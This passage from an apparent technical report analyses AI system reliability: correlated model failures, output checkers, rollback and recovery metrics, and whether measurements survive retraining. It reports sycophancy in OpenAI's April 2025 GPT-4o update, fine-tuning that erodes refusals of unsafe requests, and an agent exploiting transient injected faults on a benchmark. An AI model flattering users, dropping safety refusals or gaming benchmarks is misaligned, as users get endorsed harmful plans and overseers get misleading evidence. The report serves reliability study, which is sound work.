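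| System and design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (pipeline) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen (conversation) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (evolutionary) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

MapCoder, which hands work from a planner to a coder to a debugger, lost at least twice as much as any other system on all four models. EvoMAC lost the least of the four systems on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but the second most on the other three models. The project's own figures therefore don't support its website's claim that the ranking of systems is identical for all four models and that architecture rather than model capability determines robustness.

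The size of these losses also depends on the choice of faults. The average includes settings in which every call to the model fails, which no agent design can do much about. This is probably one reason the losses look so much worse than the near-perfect ratios in the Princeton study, where faults affected tools and occurred a fifth of the time. Another is that some of the faults are hard to notice. Truncated replies did the most harm, yet existing diagnostic methods identified them correctly only 4.3% of the time. An agent can see that a server error needs a retry, but it may mistake a truncated reply for a complete one.

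In other experiments, the choice of model mattered more. In *AgentCheck*, two Gemini configurations with different prompting each passed 96 of 120 tests, while a Llama agent passed 77 and a DeepSeek agent 105. However, a larger model does not necessarily tolerate faults better. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) has the subtitle "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance".

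Woo and colleagues changed only the software that feeds text to the model. When a tool failed, their program repeated the error in a new message and added a sentence on what to do next. In one benchmark, success on visible errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. A second benchmark, which included silently corrupted data, showed no measurable gain. Given these results, the hospital should run the tests on its own installation rather than rely on a score the supplier obtained with different software.

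### Two channels that fail together

When the model itself is wrong, a traditional defence is redundancy, in which two or more channels do the same job. With two channels, a single failure does no harm as long as the system can tell which answer to use. Let p₁ and p₂ be their failure probabilities and ρ the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if two equally reliable channels always fail together. Then:

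P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two channels each fail on 5% of demands and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of demands. A correlation of 0.3 between their failures adds 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 1.4 percentage points. This raises the joint failure rate to about 1.7%, nearly seven times the rate for independent channels.

Failures of two language models are usually far from independent, whereas two sensors with separate power supplies may come close to independence. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks through pairs of agents and scored the results with fixed rules. When both agents used the same small model from Mistral, they failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of tasks. If those failures were independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but they both failed on 36.3%, a correlation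 of 0.92. Replacing the second agent with a different supplier's model of similar ability lowered the joint rate only to 33.1%.

The agents in these pairs worked in sequence, so a mistake by the first could spoil the second's input. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore tested agents that worked in parallel and never saw each other's output, and found the same pattern. Changing the model reduced the overlap in every arrangement. It made no consistent difference whether the replacement came from the same supplier or another.

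Models that fail on more than a third of their tasks are poor candidates for a safety system, and the failures of better models might overlap less. One smaller experiment suggests otherwise. With Grok 4.5 as the first agent, it failed on only 1.7% of tasks, but the published rates imply that the second agent also failed on all of those tasks. The agents again worked in sequence, so the first agent's failures may have spoiled the second agent's input.

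Researchers have found shared errors in quite different kinds of work, though their measures are not directly comparable:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. If that continues, better models will make weaker backups for one another.
- *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had copies of one model judge what a teammate believed in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. All three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as independence allows for the Claude models, and 3.5 times as often for GPT-5.4-mini.
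- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared rough numerical estimates by 15 models. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 on measures that extreme questions affect less.

Voting among several models can also fail when the models make the same mistakes. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

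The program that combines the answers can fail too. If three independent channels each fail on 5% of demands, their majority vote fails on only 0.7%. If the voting program also fails 5% of the time, the total rises to 5.7%, which is worse than a single channel. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) include the voting program's failure rate in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, where three models read official hazard codes for nine chemicals, ten times each. On chemicals with several codes, GPT-5-mini never failed in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 and a small Qwen model in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once in 70 runs, less often than the two weaker models but more often than GPT-5-mini. Nine chemicals are too few to settle whether a vote is better or worse than using GPT-5-mini alone.

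### Why reliabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Engineers often estimate a system's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts. If a task needs two steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the estimate is 90.25%, which is correct only if the steps fail independently.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show that whether multiplying rates overestimates or underestimates reliability depends on how the parts connect. When every step has to succeed, overlapping failures help, because two failures on the same task spoil only one task. With a correlation of 0.3, the two-step system succeeds 91.7% of the time, slightly above the product of the steps' success rates. When one channel backs up another, the system fails only if both channels fail together, so overlapping failures make it less safe than the product of the failure rates suggests.

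A guaranteed success rate that assumes nothing about how failures overlap is safe but often too low to be useful. Suppose a task needs four steps that each succeed 75% of the time. If their failures never coincided, each step would fail on a different quarter of the tasks and the system would never succeed, so the guaranteed rate is zero.

The remedy is to record which parts fail on the same tasks. In a test of four agents, data on single agents and pairs let Bhardwaj and colleagues guarantee only that all four would succeed on at least 24.6% of tasks. Adding data on groups of three raised that minimum to 41.2%. All four actually succeeded on 53.3% of tasks. A team that can run the complete system should count its failures directly.

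### Scoring a fallback or output checker

An output checker examines the model's answers and sends suspicious ones to a fallback, such as a simpler rule or a person. It can make two kinds of mistake, so it needs two scores. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Suppose the hospital's model sorts 1,000 letters and gets 50 wrong:

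| | Checker flags | Checker passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model was wrong (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Model was right (950) | 38 | 912 |

The miss rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%, and the false-alarm rate is 38 out of 950, or 4%. If nurses correctly sort every flagged letter, failures fall from 50 to 10. Nurses make mistakes too, and Tunctürk and colleagues suggest treating a human reviewer as another component with its own failure probability. If the nurses leave one in ten of the flagged errors uncorrected, 14 failures remain.

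Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false when errors are rare. If a better model got only 5 letters in 1,000 wrong, the same checker would catch 4 of them and raise about 40 false alarms. Staff who find a real error in only one of every eleven flagged letters may stop looking carefully.

Many checkers score each output and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the hospital has to weigh the harm of delaying an urgent letter against the use of a nurse's time. The discrimination measure from the Princeton study shows how favourable this trade-off can be. When the measure is 0.5, flagging a fifth of the letters would catch only about a fifth of the errors.

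Testers can estimate a checker's false-alarm rate by including cases that it should not flag. Woo and colleagues tested the program that spots failed tool calls on 75 cases, including some of this kind. It handled all of them as expected, but the cases were hand-picked, so the result does not give an error rate for real use. The program also leaves uncertain cases unchanged, accepting some misses to avoid false alarms.

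The miss rate is harder to estimate, because somebody has to find the errors that the checker missed. Planting errors is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own. This difference matters most when the checker is another copy of the same model, since it may share the weakness that caused the error. The hospital therefore needs a sample of real errors, each confirmed by someone who did not see the checker's result.

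By the formula for failure-free tests, the checker would have to catch 59 real errors in a row to support a miss rate of at most 5%. If the model gets one letter in twenty wrong, staff would have to review about 1,180 letters to find 59 errors, and more letters if the checker missed any.

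## Measuring recoverability

An output checker that misses one error in five lets some wrong answers reach users. Recoverability covers how soon somebody notices them, how soon the service works properly again, and how much of the damage staff can put right.

### Four quantities to record

Pan and colleagues suggest measuring recoverability by the average times to detect and repair a failure, and by how often a rollback succeeds. A rollback returns a system to an earlier version, or its data to an earlier state. Operators also need to know how much work or data they lost, which makes four quantities:

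- *Time to detect* runs from the start of a failure until a person or an alarm registers it.
- *Time to restore* runs from the start of the failure until proper service returns, so it includes the time to detect. Some teams start this clock at detection, which gives shorter figures for the same incident.
- *Work or data lost* is whatever the operator has to redo or cannot get back.
- *Rollback success rate* is the share of attempted rollbacks that bring back a working service within a stated time.

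Suppose the hospital releases a retrained version of its letter sorter on Monday morning. On Thursday morning a nurse finds several urgent letters in the routine queue, and five hours later staff have the old version running again. Measured from the release, the time to detect is 72 hours and the time to restore is 77. At 5,000 letters a month, the faulty version has sorted about 500 letters, and staff have to check them all. If the nurse had found the problem a month after the release, they would have had about 5,000 letters to check, though the rollback would still have taken five hours.

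The rollback success rate is hard to estimate because most operators attempt few rollbacks. The hospital could rehearse a rollback every month, but after twelve successes in a row the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure would still be 22%, by the formula for failure-free tests. Rehearsals are still useful because they expose specific obstacles, such as records that the new version stored in a format the old version cannot read.

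### Availability

Engineers calculate availability from two averages:

availability = mean time to failure ÷ (mean time to failure + mean time to restore).

The mean time to failure is the average period of proper service before a failure. Suppose it is 500 hours, or about three weeks, for the hospital's model. If staff can roll back in 5 hours, availability is 500 ÷ 505, or 99.0%. If they have to spend 240 hours retraining and retesting the model, availability is 500 ÷ 740, or 67.6%. To reach 99% with 240-hour repairs, the model would have to run for 23,760 hours, or about 2.7 years, between failures, which is far longer than any version lasts under a monthly refresh.

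The hospital can often run the old version while developers retrain the new one. Availability then stays at 99.0%, provided the old version is still fit for use. If doctors have revised their guidance on urgent symptoms, every stored version may be out of date, in which case staff would have to sort letters by hand until the retrained model was ready.

The 5-hour figure also assumes that somebody notices the failure at once. A model that puts letters in the wrong queue keeps running without setting off an alarm. If ten days pass before anybody notices, the time to restore is 245 hours and availability falls to 67.1%, about as low as with the slow repair. A monitor that only checks whether the server responds would report 100% availability throughout.

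### Restoring the model, undoing its effects and repairing it

People use "recovery" to mean three things. Restoring an earlier model means loading its stored parameters, along with the prompts, tools and safeguards that went with them. This is usually the quickest, because the operator controls everything involved. Undoing the effects means reversing what the faulty version did while running, such as moving misrouted letters to the right queue. Repairing the model means removing the fault, typically by retraining, and then testing the result as a new version.

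An operator can finish one of these jobs without starting the others. After a rollback, the hospital has a working model, but 500 letters may still be in the wrong place. If staff correct the queue but leave the new model running, it will keep misplacing letters. A retrained model may sort every future letter correctly, but that doesn't help a patient whose letter has already been in the routine queue for a month.

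An operator may be able to restore a model from saved parameters in minutes but be unable to undo what the faulty version did, because the effects may have spread to people and systems outside the operator's control. For example, a customer may have spent a mistaken refund, a recipient may have read a confidential email, or a patient may have become too ill for a treatment that would have worked six weeks earlier. The operator can then only compensate, for instance by apologising or bringing an appointment forward. The time to restore does not measure this harm, so an operator should also report how many of the faulty version's actions staff reversed, how many they could only compensate for, and how many they never traced.

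### Transactions that an agent can undo

One way to keep effects reversible is to control what an agent may do in the first place. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services, a job known as site reliability engineering. Their safety rule, transactional no-regression, borrows from databases the idea of a transaction, a set of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. A repair has four steps:

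1. The system records its current state.
2. One agent carries out a repair plan of at most 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. The system calculates a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
4. If the score is no higher than at the start, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo agent reverses them in the opposite order.

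For example, a repair might raise severity from 12 to 18 while machines restart and then bring it down to 9, so the changes stay. Another might raise it from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent reverses the changes and severity returns to 15. Since no finished repair can leave severity higher than before, a series of repairs cannot leave the service worse than the original fault did.

The guarantee allows the score to rise during a repair, and customers who use the service then get worse service. The score also covers only what its designers included, so a wrongly deleted record that sets off no alert would not change it. Most importantly, the guarantee assumes that the undo agent restores the earlier state exactly. To make this more likely, STRATUS refuses commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting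 it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult in practice, especially for interactions with the outside world. Under STRATUS's rule, the hospital's agent could move letters between queues freely but could not email a patient without a person's approval.

Chen and colleagues tested the design on 13 repair problems in a benchmark called AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o. STRATUS solved 9, and the best competing agent solved 6. With only one attempt per problem, STRATUS solved 2. With retries but no undo, so that each attempt began in the state the last one had left, it solved 3. The sample is small, but the gap between 3 and 9 suggests that most of the benefit came from returning to a clean state before trying again.

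Results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are harder to interpret. STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, but in eight problems it took advantage of injected faults that disappeared when the affected component restarted. Chen and colleagues warn that this tactic may not work on persistent faults, such as a wrong setting or defective hardware.

Some companies already use agents to shorten repairs. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of published research, reports that one system, KRCA, cut diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months, and another, XiHe, cut the time to find root causes by 25.8% across more than 3,000 incidents. The survey cautions that the operators that built the agents reported all such results themselves, and that nobody has replicated them independently.

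### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to work out detection and restoration times. One exception is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an update that made the model behind ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update involved new training, so the result counts as a retrained version here.

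OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Staff monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that on Tuesday 29 April chief executive Sam Altman said free users already had the old version and paying users would have it later that day. From the start of the release, the time to detect was about three days and the time to restore was about five.

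Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. However, the company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the model. No test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Users are likely to rate a flattering model highly, so the trial was a poor way to detect sycophancy.

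Developers had tested many of the changes separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The rollback returned ChatGPT to its earlier behaviour but could not undo the advice users had already received. OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many people acted on it.

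### Anthropic's serving bugs, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a slower recovery from faults in the software and hardware settings the company uses to run its Claude models. The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second occasionally made the model insert stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer. The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips, and could remove the most likely next word from consideration.

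| Bug | Introduced | Corrected | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Fix deployed 4 September; on all platforms by 18 September | 30 to 44 days |
| Stray characters | 25 August | Rolled back 2 September | 8 days |
| Compiler | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both) | Rolled back 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 to 18 days |

Anthropic does not give a separate detection date for each bug. Users began complaining in early August, and the company started investigating in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. The time to detect the first bug was therefore roughly three weeks or more. The end date also depends on the source. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the problem as resolved on 17 September, a day before the postmortem's end date for the last platform.

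Several things delayed detection. The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, and the early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how servers shared traffic made the bug much more common, and two days later it peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but staff did not immediately connect the two. The three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

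Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Fault tolerance can therefore lengthen the time to detect, since testers see fewer failures in a system that corrects most of its errors. An earlier workaround also delayed detection. In December 2024, engineers patched a related problem without knowing that the patch hid the compiler bug. When they removed the patch in August, believing that they had fixed the underlying cause, the bug began to affect answers.

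The share of users affected differed from the share of requests affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users fared much worse than average. Availability based on time cannot represent a service that is faulty for some users and normal for others, so the operator of such a service should report both the share of requests served properly and the share of users affected.

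Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic could not have solved its problem by loading an earlier model, because the models' parameters were not at fault. It had to correct or roll back the software around them. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 serious incidents in language model services as failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations, or the software that executes the model. Many such failures would persist if the operator changed the model, so the operator also needs a stored, working copy of the surrounding software.

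### Agents that recover from their own mistakes

Agents sometimes correct their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents corrected 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks without outside help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its desktop errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6%.

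Among errors the agents corrected, the median time to recover was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps respectively. These medians exclude uncorrected errors. On web tasks, agents corrected fewer than half of their errors, so the median across all errors is undefined. An operator's average recovery time has the same problem if it counts only closed incidents.

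Duan and colleagues found that correcting only some errors didn't help agents finish their tasks. The agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they corrected every error, 18.0% when they corrected some and 20.6% when they corrected none. The researchers also trained a program to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will fix it. The program identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that would persist, depending on the model. An operator who stepped in only when it raised an alarm would miss at least a quarter of them.

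In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six agents, located the decision that caused each failure, and recreated the computer's state at points up to 25 steps later. This produced 2,250 starting points across 100 tasks. Each agent then resumed its own failed work without any warning of the error. No agent recognised more than 44.0% of the errors at any distance from the mistake. The best recovery rate was 25.5%, by GPT-5.5 at 20 steps, although a recovery counted if any one of three attempts completed the task. By the same generous measure, GPT-5.5 completed 85.0% of tasks from a clean start on a related benchmark.

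These recovery rates are lower than Duan and colleagues' partly because the two studies count different things. Duan and colleagues included slips such as typing in the wrong box, and counted a recovery when the agent fixed the slip. Hu and colleagues used only mistakes that the agent had failed to undo, and counted a recovery only when it finished the whole task.

The errors in the harder test were difficult to notice. The median delay before an error became evident was 17 steps, and in 60% of the cases where it did, the first evidence came at the last step. Noticing an error made little difference to success. Averaged across the six agents, runs that recognised the error succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for other runs. Many agents identified a problem but left the damaged file or record as it was, or repaired only some of the consequences. An operator who records only how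 often an agent reports a mistake would therefore overestimate how often it recovers.

Hu and colleagues then trained a small open-weight model on 8,577 examples of successful recovery. The share of errors it recognised rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. Similar training on runs without mistakes raised the share to 23.6%. Full recovery remained rare when the model started long after the error. When it started 20 or more steps after the error, the trained model completed none of the tasks that its untrained version had failed, and between 3.1% and 15.2% of those that two other agents had failed.

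Benchmarks that tell the agent about a fault cannot measure how long the agent takes to detect it. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) puts an agent in charge of a running online service and introduces faults on a hidden schedule, sometimes several at once, so the agent has to find each fault from its effects on the service.

The choice of score can also hide poor recovery. Some benchmarks run an agent repeatedly from the same failure and check whether the same recovery action comes out best each time. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, prove that this agreement cannot distinguish good recovery from bad. Suppose two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time, and another two 20% and 10%. In both pairs, if a tester tries each action once, the better action wins 18% of the time, the worse one wins 8% and they tie 74% of the time. Most ties in the first pair occur because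 both actions succeed, and most in the second because both fail. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the success rates and the share of cases in which every action failed alongside agreement, which requires no extra testing.

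## Which measures still hold after retraining

Suppose the hospital measures its letter sorter during April. It records the sorter's failure rate, the output checker's miss rate and a time of five hours for a rehearsed rollback. On 1 May it releases a retrained sorter, and only some of those measurements still apply.

Whether a number still applies after retraining depends mainly on what it describes (its measured object), which can be one version of the model, the training procedure that produces versions, the surrounding system of ordinary software, or the operator's practice. The table sorts the main measures covered so far by measured object. This sorting is the report's own, not taken from a standard, and assumes that the hospital retrains the model and changes nothing else.

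| Measure | Measured object | Does a value carry over? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, or the bound from a failure-free test | One version | No | Collect it again |
| Accuracy, outcome consistency, pass^k, prompt robustness | One version | No | Repeat the same tasks with the same settings |
| Calibration and discrimination | One version | No | Repeat the same tasks with the same settings |
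| Rate and severity of violations | One version | No | Repeat with the same rules and the same judge |
| Share of its own mistakes that an agent corrects | One version | No | Repeat the same tasks with the same settings |
| Overlap between two models' failures | A pair of versions | No | Measure again after retraining either model |
| Accuracy ratio under tool faults | A version and the surrounding system | Partly | Ordinary software, not the model, handles the retries and fallbacks |
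| Miss and false-alarm rates of a checker | A checker and a version | Partly | The new version makes the same kinds of error |
| Time to detect | Surrounding system and operator's practice | Partly | The alarms respond to the new version's failures |
| Time to restore by rollback | Surrounding system and operator's practice | Yes | The old version is still available and fit for use, and the alarms still work |
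| Rollback success rate | Surrounding system and operator's practice | Yes | The old version can still read current records |
| Time to repair by retraining | Training procedure and operator's practice | Partly | Data, computing power and tests are similar |
| Share of actions that staff can undo | Surrounding system | Yes | The new version takes the same kinds of action |
| Availability | A version and the operator's practice | No | Recalculate with the new version's time to failure |

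### Testing the sorting

Even the values marked "yes" can fail to carry over. The five-hour rollback is a good guide only if the hospital has kept the old version and doctors haven't revised their guidance since. Rollback is also only part of the time to restore. In the earlier example, 72 of the 77 hours passed before a nurse noticed the misplaced letters, and that delay depends on what the new version gets wrong. An alarm that goes off when the model marks unusually few letters as urgent would catch a version that misses many urgent letters, but not one that misses some and wrongly marks an equal number of routine letters as urgent.

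A checker can fail in the same way if its developers tuned it to the old model's errors. In the earlier example, the checker caught 40 of the old model's 50 errors. Suppose most of those errors were on letters without the word "urgent", and the checker looks for exactly those letters. The retrained model handles such letters well but misreads handwriting from a new clinic. It makes only 30 errors, but the checker catches 6 of them, so 24 errors now go uncaught instead of 10.

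How long a checker keeps working may depend on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes, small programs that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it will get a task right. The researchers trained probes at one stage of a model's training and tested them at later stages. One design, trained after 200,000 steps, still had a discrimination score of about 0.75 on the final model. Another, which learns small adjustments to particular parameters, became obsolete as those parameters drifted. The researchers conclude that the durable probe had picked up something fixed by the model's architecture. The evidence for this is limited because each test stayed within one training run, and a model trained afresh might organise its internal activity differently.

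In the AgentChaos experiments on faulty replies, MapCoder did worst on every model, whereas the order of the other designs varied. This supports the claim that some measured values depend on the surrounding system rather than the model, but only where the differences are large. Large weaknesses in the surrounding software are therefore likely to persist after retraining, but small differences between designs may not.

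### A record that never gets longer

Pan and colleagues want teams to document a change to any part of a system and retest whatever the change affects. A team that edits a prompt about refunds may have a fair idea of what to retest. After retraining, a team cannot safely leave anything out of the new tests.

Consider a service that handles 2,000 demands a month and replaces its model every month. It never fails, and its operator judges each version only on that version's own demands. By the formula for failure-free tests, the 95% upper bound for a version is

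1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015,

or about 1.5 failures in 1,000 demands. The next version starts from nothing. After ten years and 240,000 demands without a failure, the operator still cannot support a better claim than 1.5 in 1,000 for any one version. Each version reaches even that bound only at the end of its month, just as the operator replaces it. Halfway through the month, the bound is about 3 in 1,000.

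The letter sorter does worse, because each version meets only about 250 urgent letters in its month. Its best bound is about 1.2%.

Adding the months together gives a bound of about 1.2 failures in 100,000 demands, but this bounds only the average failure rate of the 120 versions. It would bound the failure rate of a single system only if that system had handled all 240,000 demands unchanged. One version could have had a rate of 1.5 in 1,000 while the other 119 had a rate of zero. The average also excludes the version that the operator will release tomorrow. Reusing part of an old record therefore requires some reason to believe that the versions are alike.

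The operator could also retrain every two months, which would halve the bound but leave the model out of date for longer. Or the operator could test each version before release on about 3,000 stored demands with known answers. That would support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 if the stored demands still resemble current ones.

### Similar scores, different behaviour

Getting the same score on the same test is weaker evidence that two versions are alike than it looks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed this with models that differed only by chance. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score about equally well on data like the training data. The procedure does not favor any of these models over the others, although they may behave very differently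 on other data.

In one experiment, the group trained 50 image classifiers on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. Average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Two models typically gave different answers for about 16% of even the ordinary images.

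The group found similar differences in a medical model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of the last training stage. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies that were about equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras were calibrated quite differently on the new one. The new camera's test set had only 287 photographs, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test indicated that the small sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

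D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from flawed training data. If the data alone caused the defects, models trained in the same way should share them. The hospital could have either problem. If almost every urgent letter in its data contains both the word "urgent" and a description of dangerous symptoms, one version may learn to rely on the word and the next on the symptoms. Both would sort the test letters equally well. Retraining could replace the safer version with the riskier one even if nobody changed the data or the code.

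The 2020 models were much smaller than today's language models, but researchers still study the problem. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer, argues for stress tests that measure more than a model's average performance. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that overall accuracy can hide new errors on cases an earlier version got right, which only a case-by-case comparison would reveal.

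Safety behaviour can change in a similarly hidden way. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models' training to refuse harmful requests survives fine-tuning on harmless material. They used two small open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, and two sets of 14,624 general questions and answers with no safety-related questions. They fine-tuned each model on each set five times with different seeds, then gave the fine-tuned models 440 unsafe requests. In every case, these models complied substantially more often than the originals.

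The size of the change depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings produced a version that complied with 73% of the unsafe requests under one seed and 82% under another. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned the Meta model on its own answers to the same questions. It then complied with far fewer unsafe requests than after training on human answers, which suggests that the new content did more damage than retraining itself.

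These were small models, and another model judged their answers, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems. Later work treats the weakness as established and looks for its cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filtering out harmful training examples does not prevent it, because harmless examples can also cause it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. Even if the hospital fine-tuned a general-purpose model only on referral letters, it would need to repeat the safety tests.

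### Claims about the training procedure

Refusals weakened with every seed, so the weakening seems to be a property of the procedure, whereas the 73% figure applies to one version. An operator who retrains often may prefer to make claims about the procedure, since it stays in use after each version is replaced. Ashmore and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can assure a machine-learning component without understanding the process that produces and uses it.

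The sample for such a claim consists of versions. Suppose the hospital wants to show that its procedure produces an acceptable version at least 95% of the time. If the true share were 95%, the chance of n acceptable versions in a row would be 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59 (0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048). The hospital therefore needs 59 acceptable versions in a row to make the claim with 95% confidence. The 5,000 letters that each version sorts do not reduce this number, because they are evidence about only that version.

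With monthly retraining, 59 versions take almost five years. If one of them is unacceptable, the hospital needs 93 in total. To claim that 99% of versions are acceptable, it would need 299 acceptable versions in a row, which takes almost 25 years. After one year in which all 12 versions were acceptable, it can claim only that at least 78% are.

Even if exactly 95% of versions were acceptable, a year of monthly releases would have a 46% chance of including at least one bad version. Each version also has to be tested. If "acceptable" means at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands, each version needs its own 2,995 failure-free demands, or 176,705 for all 59.

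The calculation requires the data and the procedure to stay the same, but the hospital retrains because its letters change. Over five years, clinics open, guidance changes and engineers improve the code. The hospital could define its procedure more loosely, for example as training on the latest twelve months of letters with whatever code is current. It would then have to assume that future changes in the letters will be no harder to handle than past ones, an assumption that 59 good versions cannot prove.

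The versions also need to be independent. If the hospital fine-tunes each version from the last, or trains successive versions on mostly the same letters, a fault or a strength can pass from one to the next. A run of 59 versions may then provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

*Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) compared saved states from the training of two language models, OLMo 3 and Apertus. A measure of the models' internal activity changed in different directions over the two runs. Because each saved state was trained from the previous one, the paper describes the results as the course of each run and does not treat the states as independent samples. It adds that single runs cannot support general conclusions about training.

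A developer could get independent versions quickly by training many models in parallel on the same data with different seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did. If all fifty models in such a set were acceptable, that would support a claim that at least 94% are acceptable. The claim would cover variation between seeds but not the effect of next month's data. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) recommends comparing training procedures with a statistical method that averages results over seeds and accounts for the limited size of the test set. Training a large language model dozens of times would be far too expensive for most developers, but repeating a small fine-tune may be affordable.

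Readers sometimes don't realise that a published score describes a training procedure rather than a particular model. The headline score of *ConvMemory v2* (2026), a program that ranks stored conversation passages by relevance, is 0.6560, an average over five training runs. Its developers did not save those five models, and the downloadable model was trained separately with the same recipe. They warn that its score should be consistent with 0.6560 but not identical. Anyone who needs a score for the downloadable model has to test it.

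### When a retrained system is still the same system

The dispute over whether the May model is the same system as the April one affects contracts, insurance and regulation. On the strictest view in philosophy, two artefacts are the same only if they have the same physical make-up, so every retraining creates a new system. Other philosophers think artefacts have no clear conditions of identity, and cite puzzles such as the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one until none of the original wood is left.

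Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes a more permissive test. A retrained system is the same if three things are equal before and after:

- its function, such as sorting referral letters by urgency
- its trustworthiness profile, the list of commitments it has to meet, such as accuracy above 90%
- its trustworthiness level, a grade for how well it meets them

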